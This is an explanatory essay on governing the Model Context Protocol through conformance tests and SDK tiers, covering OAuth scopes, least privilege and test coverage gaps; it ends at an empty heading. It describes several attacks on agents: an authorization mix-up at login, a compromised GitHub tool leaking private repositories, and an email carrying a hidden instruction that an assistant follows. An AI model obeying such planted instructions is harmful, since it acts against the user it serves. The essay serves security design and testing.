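# Conformance testing and certification as a way to govern the protocols that connect AI agents to tools

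## What agent tool protocols and conformance tests are

An AI agent is a program in which a language model produces text and also chooses actions, such as opening a file, querying a database or sending an email. Each action requires a connection to outside software, and developers at first wrote these connections one by one. An agent tool protocol replaces them with a shared set of message rules, so that any agent that follows the rules can discover and call any tool that follows them. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published it in November 2024 and a year later contributed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, according to Constellation Research's *Agentic AI Foundation launches with MCP, other AI agent standards* (2025).

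The MCP specification contains message formats and security rules, such as which credentials a server has to refuse and when a user should get the chance to say no. Many unrelated developers write the software it describes, and some leave rules out, by mistake or to save time. Other industries have addressed this problem with conformance testing. Someone turns the specification into tests, someone runs them on products, and a party with enough market power rejects the products that fail. Whether this can work for agent tools depends a good deal on which messages the protocol uses and who sees them.

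Most developers build on MCP with its software development kits (SDKs), so downloads of these libraries indicate its reach. In July 2026, the MCP project reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its four best-supported SDKs (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *AgentRFC*, a security analysis of agent protocols, had cited 97 million in March (Zheng and Zhang, 2026). An unknown share of downloads comes from automated build systems, so the counts measure activity better than they measure users. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) called the protocol a de facto standard and listed deployments in business, finance, law and software development.

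### One tool call, from request to answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find last month's electricity bill in a cloud folder and report the total. MCP divides the work among a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application the user sees. It runs the model, holds the conversation and contains the clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. The server is the program that offers tools, and in this example a storage company operates it. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for consent, user authorization and security policy.

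The sequence in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) runs like this:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the inputs it takes.
2. The host gives these descriptions to the model along with the user's request. The model picks a tool, say a file search, and fills in the inputs.
3. The host may show the user the proposed call and wait for approval.
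4. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and inputs. If the server protects its data, the request also carries a credential.
5. The server checks the request, searches the folder and returns the result.
6. The host adds the result to the model's context, and the model answers the user or chooses another call.

The July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake and the session, so the server has to evaluate each request using only the information sent with it.

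The user grants permission in two places. One is a consent page in the browser, which appears when the user connects the storage account and covers every later call within the grant. The other is the approval prompt at step 3, which covers a single call. The server acts on the permission at step 5, usually on another company's machine. The host holds the conversation, so it has the information needed to judge whether a search serves the user's request. The server receives only the call, because Model Context Protocol is designed to keep servers from reading the whole conversation. The server can therefore check that a credential permits the search, but not whether the user wanted it.

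The host's developer decides whether the approval prompt appears, because the Model Context Protocol specification recommends the prompt but does not make it mandatory. Internet specifications mark a requirement with MUST, a recommendation with SHOULD and an option with MAY. An implementer may set a SHOULD aside for good reason. Sentences marked MUST or SHOULD are the normative requirements of a specification. Under the security duties listed in the protocol's tools chapter, servers MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. Clients SHOULD prompt the user before sensitive operations, show the inputs before sending them and keep a log. The user's ability to refuse a call is also a SHOULD.

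Zheng and Zhang base their analysis on this difference. A server that violates a MUST does not conform, while a host that does not follow a SHOULD has a weakness. If the specification does not address an issue, the fault is in the specification rather than in any product.

Zheng and Zhang found that agent-to-agent protocols, which do a different job from MCP, leave a good deal unspecified. In A2A (Agent-to-Agent), an agent publishes a card that lists its skills and security schemes. Another agent sends it a task, whose status changes from submitted to working and then to completed, failed or cancelled. An MCP tool takes defined inputs and returns a result, whereas an A2A agent decides how to do the task and may pass part of it to a third agent. Zheng and Zhang found no rule in A2A that limits how much authority agents can pass along such a chain.

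### Tokens, scopes and audiences

MCP's permission system draws on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. Web pages that ask whether an app may see your calendar use OAuth.

An OAuth access token works much like a hotel key card. The front desk, like an authorization server, checks the guest's identity and issues the card. The card opens room 412 and the gym, which correspond to the token's scopes. It works only in that hotel, which corresponds to the token's audience, the one server where the token is supposed to work. The card stops working at checkout. Until then, anyone holding it can get in, because the lock doesn't check identity.

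In the electricity bill example, the client's first request arrives without a token, and the server replies with the status code 401 and the scope the client needs. In the example in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), that scope is `files:read`. The client opens the authorization server's page in the browser, the user agrees, and the client receives a token that it attaches to every later request. If the user then asks the assistant to save a note in the folder, the server replies with 403 and the scope `files:write`. The client can then request a new token that covers the old scopes and the new one, so its permissions grow as the work goes on. When a 401 reply names no scope, the client is advised to request every scope on the server's published list, which server developers are supposed to keep short.

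The audience rule is stricter. A client MUST name the target server whenever it requests a token, and a server MUST refuse any token issued for another server. Without that check, a dishonest server could use a token it received from a client to access another server.

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol, and the OAuth rules cover only servers reached over the web. A server that runs on the user's own computer and exchanges messages directly with the host gets its credentials from its environment instead. The NSA reported in May 2026 that many implementations omit authentication.

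### Least privilege

The principle most often invoked for limiting such permissions is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder proposed it in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their main reason was to limit damage, since a program that cannot write to a file cannot ruin it, whether through a bug or an attack. They also wanted to make audits easier, because if few programs hold a privilege, few need examining when somebody misuses it.

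Two of their other principles are also relevant to MCP. Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized, which is roughly what a server does when it inspects the token on each request. Fail-safe defaults deny access until somebody grants it.

Scopes are a natural way to express least privilege, since reading and writing are separate permissions. But applying least privilege requires knowing what a program's job needs. A conventional program has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list those needs in advance, while an agent's job changes with each user request. The scope `files:read` may be exactly right for summarising everything in a folder, but it is far too broad for reading one electricity bill because it can't be limited to a single file.

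The NSA describes a case of this with GitHub, the code-hosting service. Users of the GitHub MCP server gave its tools blanket access to act for them, which could include reading and writing to all their repositories, public and private. A malicious or compromised tool could then copy private content into a public repository without the user's knowledge. Because the user granted too much access, every message involved can be valid under MCP, with a genuine token, the correct audience and a scope that covers the call.

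### Tests, declarations and certificates

A conformance test checks whether an implementation behaves as its specification requires. To test the audience rule, a tester might send a server a genuine token meant for another server and check that the server refuses it. If the server returns the files, it fails. The MCP project maintains its own test suite.

An interoperability test checks whether two products work together, and its result can differ from that of a conformance test. A client that never names the target server when it requests a token may work perfectly with a server that never checks the token's audience, even though both violate a MUST requirement. Users notice within minutes when two products fail to connect, but ordinary use would not reveal this fault, so someone has to look for it deliberately.

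A reference implementation is working code published to show one valid way to implement a specification. Developers tend to copy it, including its faults.

Vouching for a test result is a separate step from running the test. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, supplies the vocabulary for this step. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that a product, process or person meets specified requirements, and the standard classifies assessments by who performs them. For an MCP server, the developer would be the first party, a bank that vets the server before its staff connect to it would be a second party, and a laboratory with no stake in the server's sale or use would be a third party.

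*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes testing from attestation, which is the issuing of a statement that the product meets the requirements. A statement issued by the maker is a supplier's declaration of conformity, and one issued by an independent body is a certification. Companies often use the term more loosely and speak of "self-certification", so a certificate means little unless the buyer knows who issued it.

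According to Carnahan and Phelps, declarations generally suit cases where a fault would do little harm, or where there are penalties and ways to remove bad products from the market. A server that can read a whole mailbox does not look like a low-harm product. Third-party certification can give more confidence because the certifier has to be impartial, although NIST staff point out in a presentation that certifiers have a financial interest in the assessment. Neither a declaration nor a certification is a legal guarantee, according to a note to the ISO definition that the European cloud project Gaia-X reprints in *Attestation*.

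A statement of conformance also covers only what its standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a standard for the electrical safety of the cord gives a buyer no assurance about the heating element. Similarly, passing every test of message format gives no assurance about an MCP server's permissions.

### What "enforce" can mean

People who ask whether a protocol can enforce least privilege may have quite different things in mind.

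They may mean detecting a violation. A tester sends the wrong-audience token, receives the files and records a failure, but the server keeps running.

They may mean deterring one with a penalty, such as a fine or a lost listing. Carnahan and Phelps describe how the US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent testing of children's products and combines it with civil and criminal penalties, import checks and a recall system. Such deterrence requires detection and a party willing to act on the result.

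Or they may mean blocking the violation while the program runs. A server that returns 403 to a write request made with a read-only token blocks the write, whether or not anyone has tested the server.

The distinction between testing and blocking helps interpret a sentence from the MCP documentation that the NSA quotes: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." This seems right about blocking, because no message format can make a host display an approval prompt. It leaves open whether a tester could find the hosts that lack one, and whether anyone could penalize their developers for the omission. A tester can also check that a block exists, at least for the cases the tester thought to try.

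### From a written rule to a sanction

Several separate steps lie between a sentence in a specification and a safer product, and a regime can fail at any of them, as the audience rule shows.

To test a rule, the tester must be able to provoke a violation and see it from outside the product. The rule must also be precise enough to check. MCP's requirement to refuse tokens issued for other servers is precise enough. MCP also has a MUST for "proper access controls", but it leaves the tester to decide what "proper" means.

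Most developers take their token checks from an SDK or adapt sample code rather than write their own, so one fault or one fix can reach many servers at once.

A safety property that holds for each product separately can fail when the products are combined, such as when a server that passes on its own runs beside other servers in the same host or behind a bridge to A2A. Zheng and Zhang call the property missing in these cases "composition safety".

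Products and rules also change. The specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time, and the specification itself will soon change on a schedule. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets two releases a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027. A certificate describes the version that the assessor examined. Certifiers use the term "surveillance" for the repeated checks that keep it valid.

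The remaining step, the sanction, requires a gatekeeper that can deny a product access to a market, use of a name, a listing or a connection. Without one, a developer whose server fails the audience test can release it anyway without penalty.

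## How a written rule becomes a test in the Model Context Protocol

Anyone who wants to change MCP writes a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), which describes the change and the reasons for it. Before 2026, the project did not require a change to come with a test. SDK maintainers wrote code from the English text and hoped others read it the same way. Tests added later sometimes showed that two supposedly compliant SDKs behaved differently. SEP-2484, dated 27 March 2026 and listed as Final, requires most new rules to come with a test.

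### The path to Final

The author of a proposal needs a working group to sponsor it and a prototype that reviewers can run. The Core Maintainers, who decide what enters the protocol, then accept the proposal, reject it or return it with comments. Acceptance settles the design, but the proposal joins the specification only when its sponsor, the person who steers it for the working group, marks it Final. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal that changes observable behaviour has to meet three conditions before the sponsor can do so:

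1. The project's conformance repository contains a test scenario tagged with the proposal's number.
2. A traceability file accompanies the scenario. It has a row for every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal's specification text, and each row gives either the check that tests the sentence or the reason why no check does.
3. The proposal's reference implementation passes the scenario.

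Behaviour counts as observable if the program at the other end of the connection can detect it. The evidence may be a message, an HTTP header or status code (such as a server's 403 reply), an OAuth redirect or, for a server on the same computer, its output and exit code. A client's private log does not count, because the server cannot see it.

The project already required a reference implementation, which proves that somebody can build the feature but reflects only one valid reading of the text. In an example from Model Context Protocol, a maintainer working in Rust can learn little from a TypeScript reference about whether the Rust code is correct. A test specifies what every implementation must do, and the Rust maintainer can run it. If the code seems to follow the text but fails the test, the text may be ambiguous, which is easier to fix before the proposal is Final.

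The project rates its SDKs partly by the percentage of tests they pass, so if the test suite lagged behind the specification, an SDK could score 100% while lacking major features.

Anyone may write the scenario, and the repository's maintainers review its code. The sponsor checks that the traceability file is complete and decides which sentences count as normative requirements. This gives much discretion to someone who presumably wants the proposal to succeed. The project considered letting the conformance maintainers judge whether the tests were sufficient, but rejected the idea because it would give a veto to people nobody had elected to approve specification changes. Instead, it relies on anyone being able to see when a file lists, for example, ten MUSTs and eight exclusions, and the sponsor is supposed to push back.

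If a test and the specification disagree, the specification prevails and the test has a bug. mcpkit's *Conformance Coverage*, a report on how an independent MCP library fares in the suite, records one failure that the library's developer attributes to the official test mixing up two data formats. An implementer who finds such an error opens an issue that cites the relevant part of the specification. Once a conformance maintainer labels the test as disputed, it stops counting towards any SDK's rating until the dispute is resolved. Either side can take a fundamental disagreement to the Core Maintainers.

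### How the suite runs

The suite tests a server by acting as a client, and tests a client by acting as a server. It doesn't need access to their source code. So far it has been used mainly on SDKs. An SDK is a library and does nothing by itself, so its maintainers use it to build a small server and a small client for the suite to test. *SDKs Tiering System* (Harper and Weinberger, 2025) sketched an early version of such a server, with one tool that returns a line of text and another that returns an image.

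To test a server, the maintainer starts it and gives the test suite its address. The suite connects, lists the tools, calls them, sends some faulty requests and compares the replies with the specification. To test a client, the maintainer supplies the command that starts it, as in the Model Context Protocol's examples. The suite sets up a simulated server, runs the client against it and records what the client sends.

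A scenario is one such exchange, and it usually contains many checks, each with a fixed name. A check reports success, failure or a warning. According to Model Context Protocol's *AGENTS.md*, the repository's guide for human and AI contributors, violating a MUST produces a failure and violating a SHOULD produces a warning. The automated builds treat warnings as failures, so, according to the guide, the maintainers of a top-tier SDK also have to satisfy any SHOULD that has a check.

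Contributors also have to test each new scenario by supplying a correct implementation, which must pass, and a deliberately broken one, which must fail. Without the broken one, a check that passes every implementation would go unnoticed.

### A login scenario from start to finish

SEP-2468 defends against an attack on the login step. An MCP client often connects to many servers, which may use different authorization servers, and an attacker can try to make the client mistake one authorization server for another.

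Suppose a user of the storage company from the earlier example adds a puzzle-game server run by an attacker. The client sends the browser to the attacker's authorization server, which redirects it to the storage company's login page. The user sees a familiar page and agrees. The storage company then sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code that can be exchanged for one access token. The client still treats this as the login for the game, so it sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token to the user's files.

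As a defence, the authorization server puts its own identifier, called the issuer, into the redirect as an extra parameter named `iss`. The client compares it with the issuer it recorded at the start. In this case the client expected the game's issuer but finds the storage company's, so it stops. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the release candidate containing this rule, called the check a low-cost mitigation and noted that such attacks are more common where one client connects to many servers.

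The suite tests a client by simulating the bad reply:

1. The suite starts a simulated MCP server and a simulated authorization server, then the client.
2. The client sends a request, receives a 401 reply and looks up the authorization server's metadata. It checks the issuer given there and records it.
3. The client begins the login. The simulated authorization server returns a redirect with a code and the wrong `iss`.
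4. If the client discards the code, the check reports success. If the client tries to exchange the code for a token, the check reports failure.

Some authorization servers announce in their metadata that they send `iss`, and others never send it. The correct behaviour therefore depends on what the server has announced:

| Authorization server | Redirect contains `iss` | Redirect lacks `iss` |
| --- | --- | --- |
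| Announces that it sends `iss` | Compare, and reject a mismatch | Reject |
| Makes no such announcement | Compare, and reject a mismatch | Proceed |

The suite has a check for each of these four cases. The permission to proceed accommodates existing authorization servers, and the project has said that in a future version it will expect clients to reject those replies too.

Another check tests whether a client compares issuer names exactly, as the rule requires. The code change that added these scenarios describes a redirect whose `iss` matches the recorded issuer only after normalization, which could mean, for example, changing capital letters in a web address to lower case (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client that normalizes the address and accepts it fails the check.

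Under SEP-2468, authorization servers should also send `iss`, and those that do must announce it. The suite tests neither rule because it can't yet carry out a full login against an authorization server, and the traceability file links to the open issue about this gap. The proposal also forbids clients from acting on or displaying an error message that arrives with the wrong issuer. The suite has no separate check for this, partly because it has no access to the user's screen. In total, SEP-2468 has six requirements with a check and three exclusions.

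### Rules without a check

Exclusions are common. mcpkit reproduces the traceability data for twelve proposals in the July 2026 release, as of around mid-2026. Across the twelve proposals, 79 requirements had a check, 78 had a stated exclusion, and two still lacked a planned check.

So the suite covered about half of the requirements. Eighteen of the excluded requirements had become redundant or moved to an optional extension while the release was being developed. Another nine still needed test machinery, including six that needed a way to test clients that communicate with a server on the same computer. Most of the remaining 51 concern behaviour that the suite can't detect from outside.

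For a requirement that the other party can't observe, the traceability file needs only a reason for excluding it, and a proposal that contains only such requirements needs no scenario. This exemption matters for safety. The July release lets a server interrupt a call to ask the user something, such as whether to delete three files. Instead of remembering the unfinished call, the server can put its notes in a field called `requestState`, which the client returns with the user's answer. A dishonest client could edit the notes to change three files to three hundred, so the server MUST protect their integrity, for example with a cryptographic code that reveals changes. The traceability file excludes this requirement as an internal implementation choice. However, a separate check returns altered notes and expects the server to reject them, so the suite still tests the requirement's most obvious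 consequence.

The file also excludes the recommendation to tie the notes to the user who started the call and to let them expire soon. The stated reason is that their format is internal. That seems too quick, because a tester with two accounts could send one user's notes with the other user's token and see whether the server accepts them. Some exclusions reflect a real limit of testing from outside, but others may exist only because nobody has designed a test yet.

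Hardening advice is also exempt. It consists of security recommendations about how to build a robust program, rather than rules about the messages the program sends. One example is the recommendation that implementers limit the complexity of the tool schemas they accept, because a malicious schema could tie up the processor of the machine checking it. A proposal made up entirely of such advice can become Final without a test.

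Both exemptions follow from the suite's method, which tests only what a peer can see. They leave a good part of least privilege untested, including a server's internal access controls and the safe storage of tokens.

SEP-2484 isn't retroactive, so rules that predate it are another gap. One of these is the audience rule, which requires a server to refuse tokens meant for another server. According to one of the exclusions that mcpkit reproduces, the server suite did not yet treat the server under test as an OAuth-protected resource, so a server that accepted anybody's token could then have passed every official server test. mcpkit's developer covers authorization with extra scenarios from a personal copy of the repository. In the talk *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses*, Carleton (2026), the Core Maintainer who leads the testing effort, listed simulated attacks among the suite's benefits. In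 mid-2026 that description fit the client tests better than the server tests.

### The SDK tiers

For the official SDKs, test results have consequences. The project sorts them into three tiers under SEP-1730, which Harper and Weinberger proposed in October 2025. Developers had no standard way to find out which SDKs supported which features, OAuth among them, or how quickly the maintainers would fix a security fault. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* gives the current requirements, of which these are the most relevant here:

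| Requirement | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicable tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| Support for a new specification version | Before its release | Within six months | No commitment |
| Critical bugs fixed | Within seven days | Within two weeks | No requirement |

To move up, maintainers assess their own SDK, submit the evidence and ask the SDK Working Group for approval. A command added to the suite in February collects much of this evidence automatically, including how fast the maintainers respond to bug reports (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to Model Context Protocol, the group's members are the maintainers of the official SDKs, so this is what conformity assessment calls a first-party assessment, confirmed here by peers, although a separate project owns the tests.

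The group can also choose to move an SDK down a tier if tests fail continuously for four weeks on its latest stable release. The threshold is any failing test for a Tier 1 SDK and more than 20% of tests failing for a Tier 2 SDK. A relegated SDK loses its tier label, but developers can still download it.

The tier label seems to influence what maintainers work on. In March 2026 the project assessed the Ruby SDK at Tier 3. Its server passed 83.3% of the tests, more than Tier 2 requires, but the SDK had no client for the suite to test and no published roadmap. By late July, according to Model Context Protocol, its maintainers had supplied both, added several missing features and raised the server and client scores to 100%. These changes earned the SDK Tier 2, but Tier 1 also required support for the July specification, which was still in progress. The SDK reached Tier 1 later in the year. Its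 maintainers might have done all this anyway, but the improvements they reported closely match the tier requirements.

### How exclusions change a score

The percentage counts only tests for the specification version that the SDK targets. It leaves out tests marked pending or skipped, tests of experimental features, disputed tests, and tests of compatibility with older versions unless the SDK claims to support those versions. Optional extensions don't count towards any tier.

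A hypothetical SDK runs 50 tests, passes 38 and fails 12. Its raw score is 76%, too low for Tier 2. Five of the failures concern an experimental feature, three come from pending tests and two from disputed ones. Without these ten tests, the SDK passes 38 out of 40 and scores 95%, well above the Tier 2 threshold. If its maintainers also dispute the last two tests and a conformance maintainer labels them as disputed, the SDK passes 38 out of 38. Without any change to its code, it then has the 100% that Tier 1 requires, until somebody resolves the dispute.

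The score doesn't count requirements excluded in the traceability files, because they never became tests. If the suite checks half of the written requirements, a score of 100% covers only that half.

*Conformance evidence*, a record kept by the maintainers of a package for the Elixir programming language, describes a test run from August 2026. The suite ran 50 scenarios for the July specification and scored 37 of them, all of which the package passed. The package failed nine of the 13 unscored scenarios, but the run still ended with the code for success. If every scenario had counted, the score would have been 82%. Leaving out the nine was fair, since they all concern Tasks, an optional extension that the package switches off and does not advertise. But someone who sees only "37/37" can't tell whether the exclusions were fair. The maintainers publish the unscored failures and the exact version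 of the suite, and they describe the file as evidence, not certification.

The maintainers' record also shows that the suite has found real bugs and that a single run could easily miss them. During work on an earlier version, two assertions failed in a complete run, although both scenarios passed when run alone, because the fault depended on timing. After the repair, the maintainers ran the complete suite for the older specification ten times in a row without a failure.

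Tier assessments use a fixed release of the suite so that maintainers have a stable target. SDK developers also fix the version in their own builds. In June 2026, for example, halter73 (2026) moved the C# SDK from release 0.1.16 of the suite to 0.2.0-alpha.2. A new check affects a tier only when the next round of assessments adopts a newer release. Until then, an SDK with a security hole can keep its 100% score even if somebody has found the hole and written a check for it.

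A successful automated build is weaker evidence than a score, because maintainers can give the suite a list of expected failures that don't stop the build. According to Model Context Protocol, the build does fail if a listed test starts to pass and nobody updates the list, which at least keeps fixed faults from staying on it.

### The first release under the rule

The specification of 28 July 2026 was the first to require tests in the proposal process. The project locked the release candidate on 21 May and gave SDK maintainers ten weeks to implement it; Harper and Weinberger had assumed two weeks. Model Context Protocol reported that on release day all four Tier 1 SDKs (TypeScript, Python, Go and C#) supported the new version, and the Rust SDK supported it in beta. The result is respectable for a release that broke compatibility with earlier versions, but the tests and the longer window may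 explain it equally well.

Some tests were late or missing. The project merged the login scenarios for SEP-2468 on 22 May, a day after it had locked the candidate. In mcpkit's snapshot, a proposal on HTTP headers still lacked checks for two MUST-level requirements. SEP-2260, which restricts when a server may send requests to a client, had no checks for any of its twelve requirements, because another proposal in the same release had made ten of them redundant and the suite could not observe the other two.

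The next release cycle moves the tests earlier. Starting with the March 2027 release, every proposal must be Final and merged two and a half months before the release date, according to Model Context Protocol. Since a proposal that changes observable behaviour can't be Final without its test scenario, SDK maintainers should have the tests before their beta versions are due, a month after that deadline. A proposal that misses the deadline waits for a later release. If an SDK is late, the project will document the gap and publish the specification anyway.

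### Testing deployed products

An SDK's score doesn't carry over to the products developers build with it. A company can start from a Tier 1 SDK and still configure the token check badly or leave it out, and the suite won't detect this unless someone runs it on the finished product. The project lets any developer run the suite and report a percentage. For a talk in Amsterdam in September 2026, Carleton (2026) announced a hosted version that lets developers test their deployed clients and servers.

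Live products are harder to test than example servers. The suite can check the example server's greeting tool against a known correct result, but it has no such result for a bank's payment tool, and a test call to that tool might move money. Tests of login and message format should transfer more easily to live products, since they don't depend on what a tool does.

Other developers have begun to build on the official suite. The Agentic AI Foundation describes MCP Debugger, a tool that scans a server with many checks taken directly from the suite. Failures found when real clients connect to real servers can then become new checks in the suite.

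The project also wants to use the suite to write SDKs. Its roadmap of 16 November 2026 describes a planned experiment to generate a candidate Tier 1 SDK from the specification and validate it against the tests (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Human reviewers are meant to check the suite, and the project would then derive its SDKs from the suite and the specification. A careful human maintainer may implement a rule that has no test, but a generated SDK can omit that rule and still score 100%.

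## Which parts of least privilege a test can check

Least privilege requires a server to refuse calls that exceed a token's permissions, a client to request no more access than it needs, and a model to use its access only for what the user asked. The 2026 MCP specification makes some of these requirements mandatory, recommends others and has no rule for the rest.

| Requirement | Who has to meet it | Strength in MCP | What a tester can check |
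| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse a call without a token | Server | MUST, if the server uses authorization at all | Everything, with one request per operation |
| Refuse a token issued for another server | Server | MUST | Whether the server accepts the token, but not whether it forwards it |
| Refuse a call beyond the token's scope | Server | MUST, though details of the reply are a SHOULD | Everything, if the tester knows which scope each operation requires |
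| Request more scope only when needed | Client | SHOULD | Whether the client requests more than the server named |
| Offer narrow scopes | Server | No rule, only advice | Nothing, without a standard of narrowness |
| Obtain informed consent | Host, sometimes server | SHOULD, with a MUST for certain consent pages | Whether a page appears and what it displays |
| Use access only for the user's task | Host and model | No rule | Behaviour on tasks that the tester sets |

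### The refusal rules

Refusals are the easiest part of least privilege to test, because the tester only has to send a request and check the status code. But Model Context Protocol makes authorization optional, and servers reached over the web SHOULD, rather than MUST, follow its authorization chapter. A mail server that gives anyone who connects access to its mailboxes therefore breaks no MUST in that chapter, though it does break a vague MUST elsewhere about "proper access controls". As a result, a tester has little basis for failing a server that has no token check, even though it can fail one whose check is faulty.

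The NSA reported that many implementations have no authentication, and that those with it often don't distinguish between roles, such as those allowed to read a record and those allowed to create, update or delete one.

For servers that use authorization, the audience rule is a MUST, and a tester can check it by sending a token meant for another server. But according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the token carries its audience only if the authorization server supports that feature. The server being tested also MUST NOT forward a client's token to another service. The client can't see whether this happens, so a tester would have to control the other service and watch what arrives.

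The text is less clear about calls beyond a token's scope. It requires servers to validate tokens as OAuth prescribes, and OAuth requires a server to check that the scope covers the request. A list of error codes, introduced with a MUST, assigns 403 to insufficient permissions, but a later passage uses SHOULD for the same 403 reply with the missing scope named in it. A server that refused an excessive call with a different error code would therefore be hard to classify. It would protect the user's data, but the client couldn't tell which permission to request.

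### A mail server that passes 36 tests

As of mid-2026, the official suite could not yet run such tests on servers, so the example here is an invented mail server with 12 operations. Its "read" scope covers four: listing messages, searching, opening a message and downloading an attachment. Its "full" scope covers those four plus sending, replying, forwarding, archiving, labelling, deleting, adding a filter and emptying the trash.

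The tester calls every operation with no token, with a read token and with a full token:

| Token | Calls | Server must refuse | Server must allow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Read | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Full | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 36 | 20 | 16 |

The full token must also work for the four reading operations, because servers MUST recognise when a broad scope implies a narrower one. A careful tester also checks the mailbox after each refusal, since a badly written server might delete the message before returning the 403. Testing with tokens for another server would add 12 calls, all of which the server being tested must refuse.

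Suppose the server passes all 36. A user asks an assistant to archive the latest email from the landlord. The task needs two operations, searching and archiving. The read scope doesn't cover archiving, so the assistant requests the full scope. The user agrees, and the assistant gets all 12 permissions. Excess privilege is G \ N, where G is the set of granted permissions and N is the set of needed ones. Here it contains 12 − 2 = 10 permissions, including those to send mail and empty the trash.

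The server refused every request it had to refuse, and the client requested exactly the scope the server required. The excess permission comes from how the server's developer divided the permissions, and MCP has no rule about that.

Counting operations understates how much unneeded access was granted, because the search permission covers every message in the mailbox and the task concerned only one. A refusal test would also detect no fault in the NSA's GitHub case, because the tokens there covered the calls.

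### Why the messages don't contain the needed set

Ana and Ben both use the assistant with this mail server, and both have granted it the full scope. Ana asks it to archive her landlord's latest email. Ben only asks what his landlord wrote, but the email contains a hidden instruction for AI assistants to archive it, and the model follows it. In both cases the server receives a search request and then an archive request, each with a valid token.

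The needed set includes archiving for Ana but not for Ben. Any test that uses only the messages must give both runs the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them.

The messages contain the operations the assistant used, but these are a poor guide to the ones it needed. Ben's assistant used archiving without needing it. A task such as "reply if the rent is going up" needs permission to reply, even though the assistant won't use it if the rent stays the same. Administrators can sometimes remove permissions a program hasn't used for a few months, but that works best when the program's job stays the same.

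The host does have the user's request, but it is in ordinary language, so working out which permissions it requires takes interpretation. Reasonable people could disagree about whether "Tidy up my inbox" includes deleting emails.

### Policies that a monitor can enforce

This limit is older than MCP. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider asked which policies a mechanism can enforce by only watching a program run and stopping it before a forbidden step. He found that whether a run complies with such a policy must depend on that run alone, not on other runs the program might have made. Every violation must also occur at a definite step, after which nothing the program does can make the run acceptable.

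Computer scientists call a policy a safety property if every unacceptable run has a finite opening part that is already unacceptable and stays unacceptable however the run continues. The term is narrower than "safety" in ordinary speech.

One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, stop the program at its next attempt to send. MCP's scope rule is even simpler. The token's scope must cover the operation in every call, and the monitor can check this without a record of earlier calls.

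The earliest MCP specification, from late 2024, lacked another rule of this kind. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) found that a server could announce on connecting that it offered only documents, then later send prompts to the host's model. They classified this as a violation of least privilege. Both messages occur in the same run, so a rule against the mismatch would be a safety property that a tester could check.

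A monitor can't tell from a run whether an assistant had "no more than the task needs", because the task is outside the messages it monitors. A protocol could fix that by requiring the host to send a list of permitted operations with each task, which the monitor could then enforce. But somebody would still have to judge whether the list was right. A permission is unneeded if the assistant would have finished the task without it, and judging that means predicting a run that never took place.

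Unlike a monitor, a tester can carry out the missing runs. The tester could set the archiving task 12 times and disable a different operation each time. If the assistant fails only when it can't search or can't archive, those are the two operations it needs. This method fails when one operation can replace another. An assistant that can't search may list the messages instead, so the tester would conclude that it needs neither. Trying every combination of 12 permissions takes 2¹² = 4,096 runs and may produce several equally small sets that work. The result would also hold only for that task, mailbox and model.

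### Rules that would make more of it testable

Tests could check more of least privilege if the server had to publish which scope each operation requires. The reply to `tools/list` currently includes no scopes. A tester can call an operation with a token that lacks the necessary scope and read the required scope from the 403 reply, but has nothing to compare it with.

The official suite doesn't test the recommendation that a server name all the scopes an operation needs in a single reply. The stated reason, which mcpkit reproduces, is that the needed scopes have "no harness-observable ground truth". If a server asks for one scope and then another on the next attempt, the tester can't be sure that it broke the recommendation, because the specification lets servers work out the required scopes from the details of each request.

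The TypeScript SDK may offer a partial solution. SamMorrowDrums (2026), in *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)*, proposed that developers declare each tool's scopes in the server's code so that the SDK can refuse an inadequate token before the tool runs. The proposal was still open in late May 2026. It deliberately keeps the declarations out of the tool description that clients see, so an outside tester couldn't read them.

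Its review shows why a tester would want to. In the first version, a tool marked as requiring two scopes would run with either one. A reviewer found this by reading the code. An outside tester who didn't have the declaration would have seen a call succeed with one scope and had no reason to object.

With a published map, a program could generate the entire 36-call test automatically. It could also measure how coarse the scopes are without information about any user's task. For each operation, it would find the narrowest scope that covers it and count the other operations that scope allows. In the mail server, the count is 3 for each of the four reading operations and 11 for each of the other eight. The average is (4 × 3 + 8 × 11) / 12, or about 8.3. If the developer split the other eight operations into an "organise" scope and a "send" scope of four operations each, the average would fall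 to 3. Archiving the landlord's email would then require "read" and "organise", which grant eight permissions, six of them unneeded.

A developer could easily cheat this measure by merging all 12 operations into one called `mail`, with an input that selects the action. The average excess would drop to zero, but the server would be no safer. An assessor would therefore have to judge what each operation can do, which can't be determined from the map alone.

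According to the NSA, MCP has no way for the two sides to exchange role permissions when they connect, which makes it difficult to enforce or verify access boundaries between tasks or services.

### Narrow requests by default

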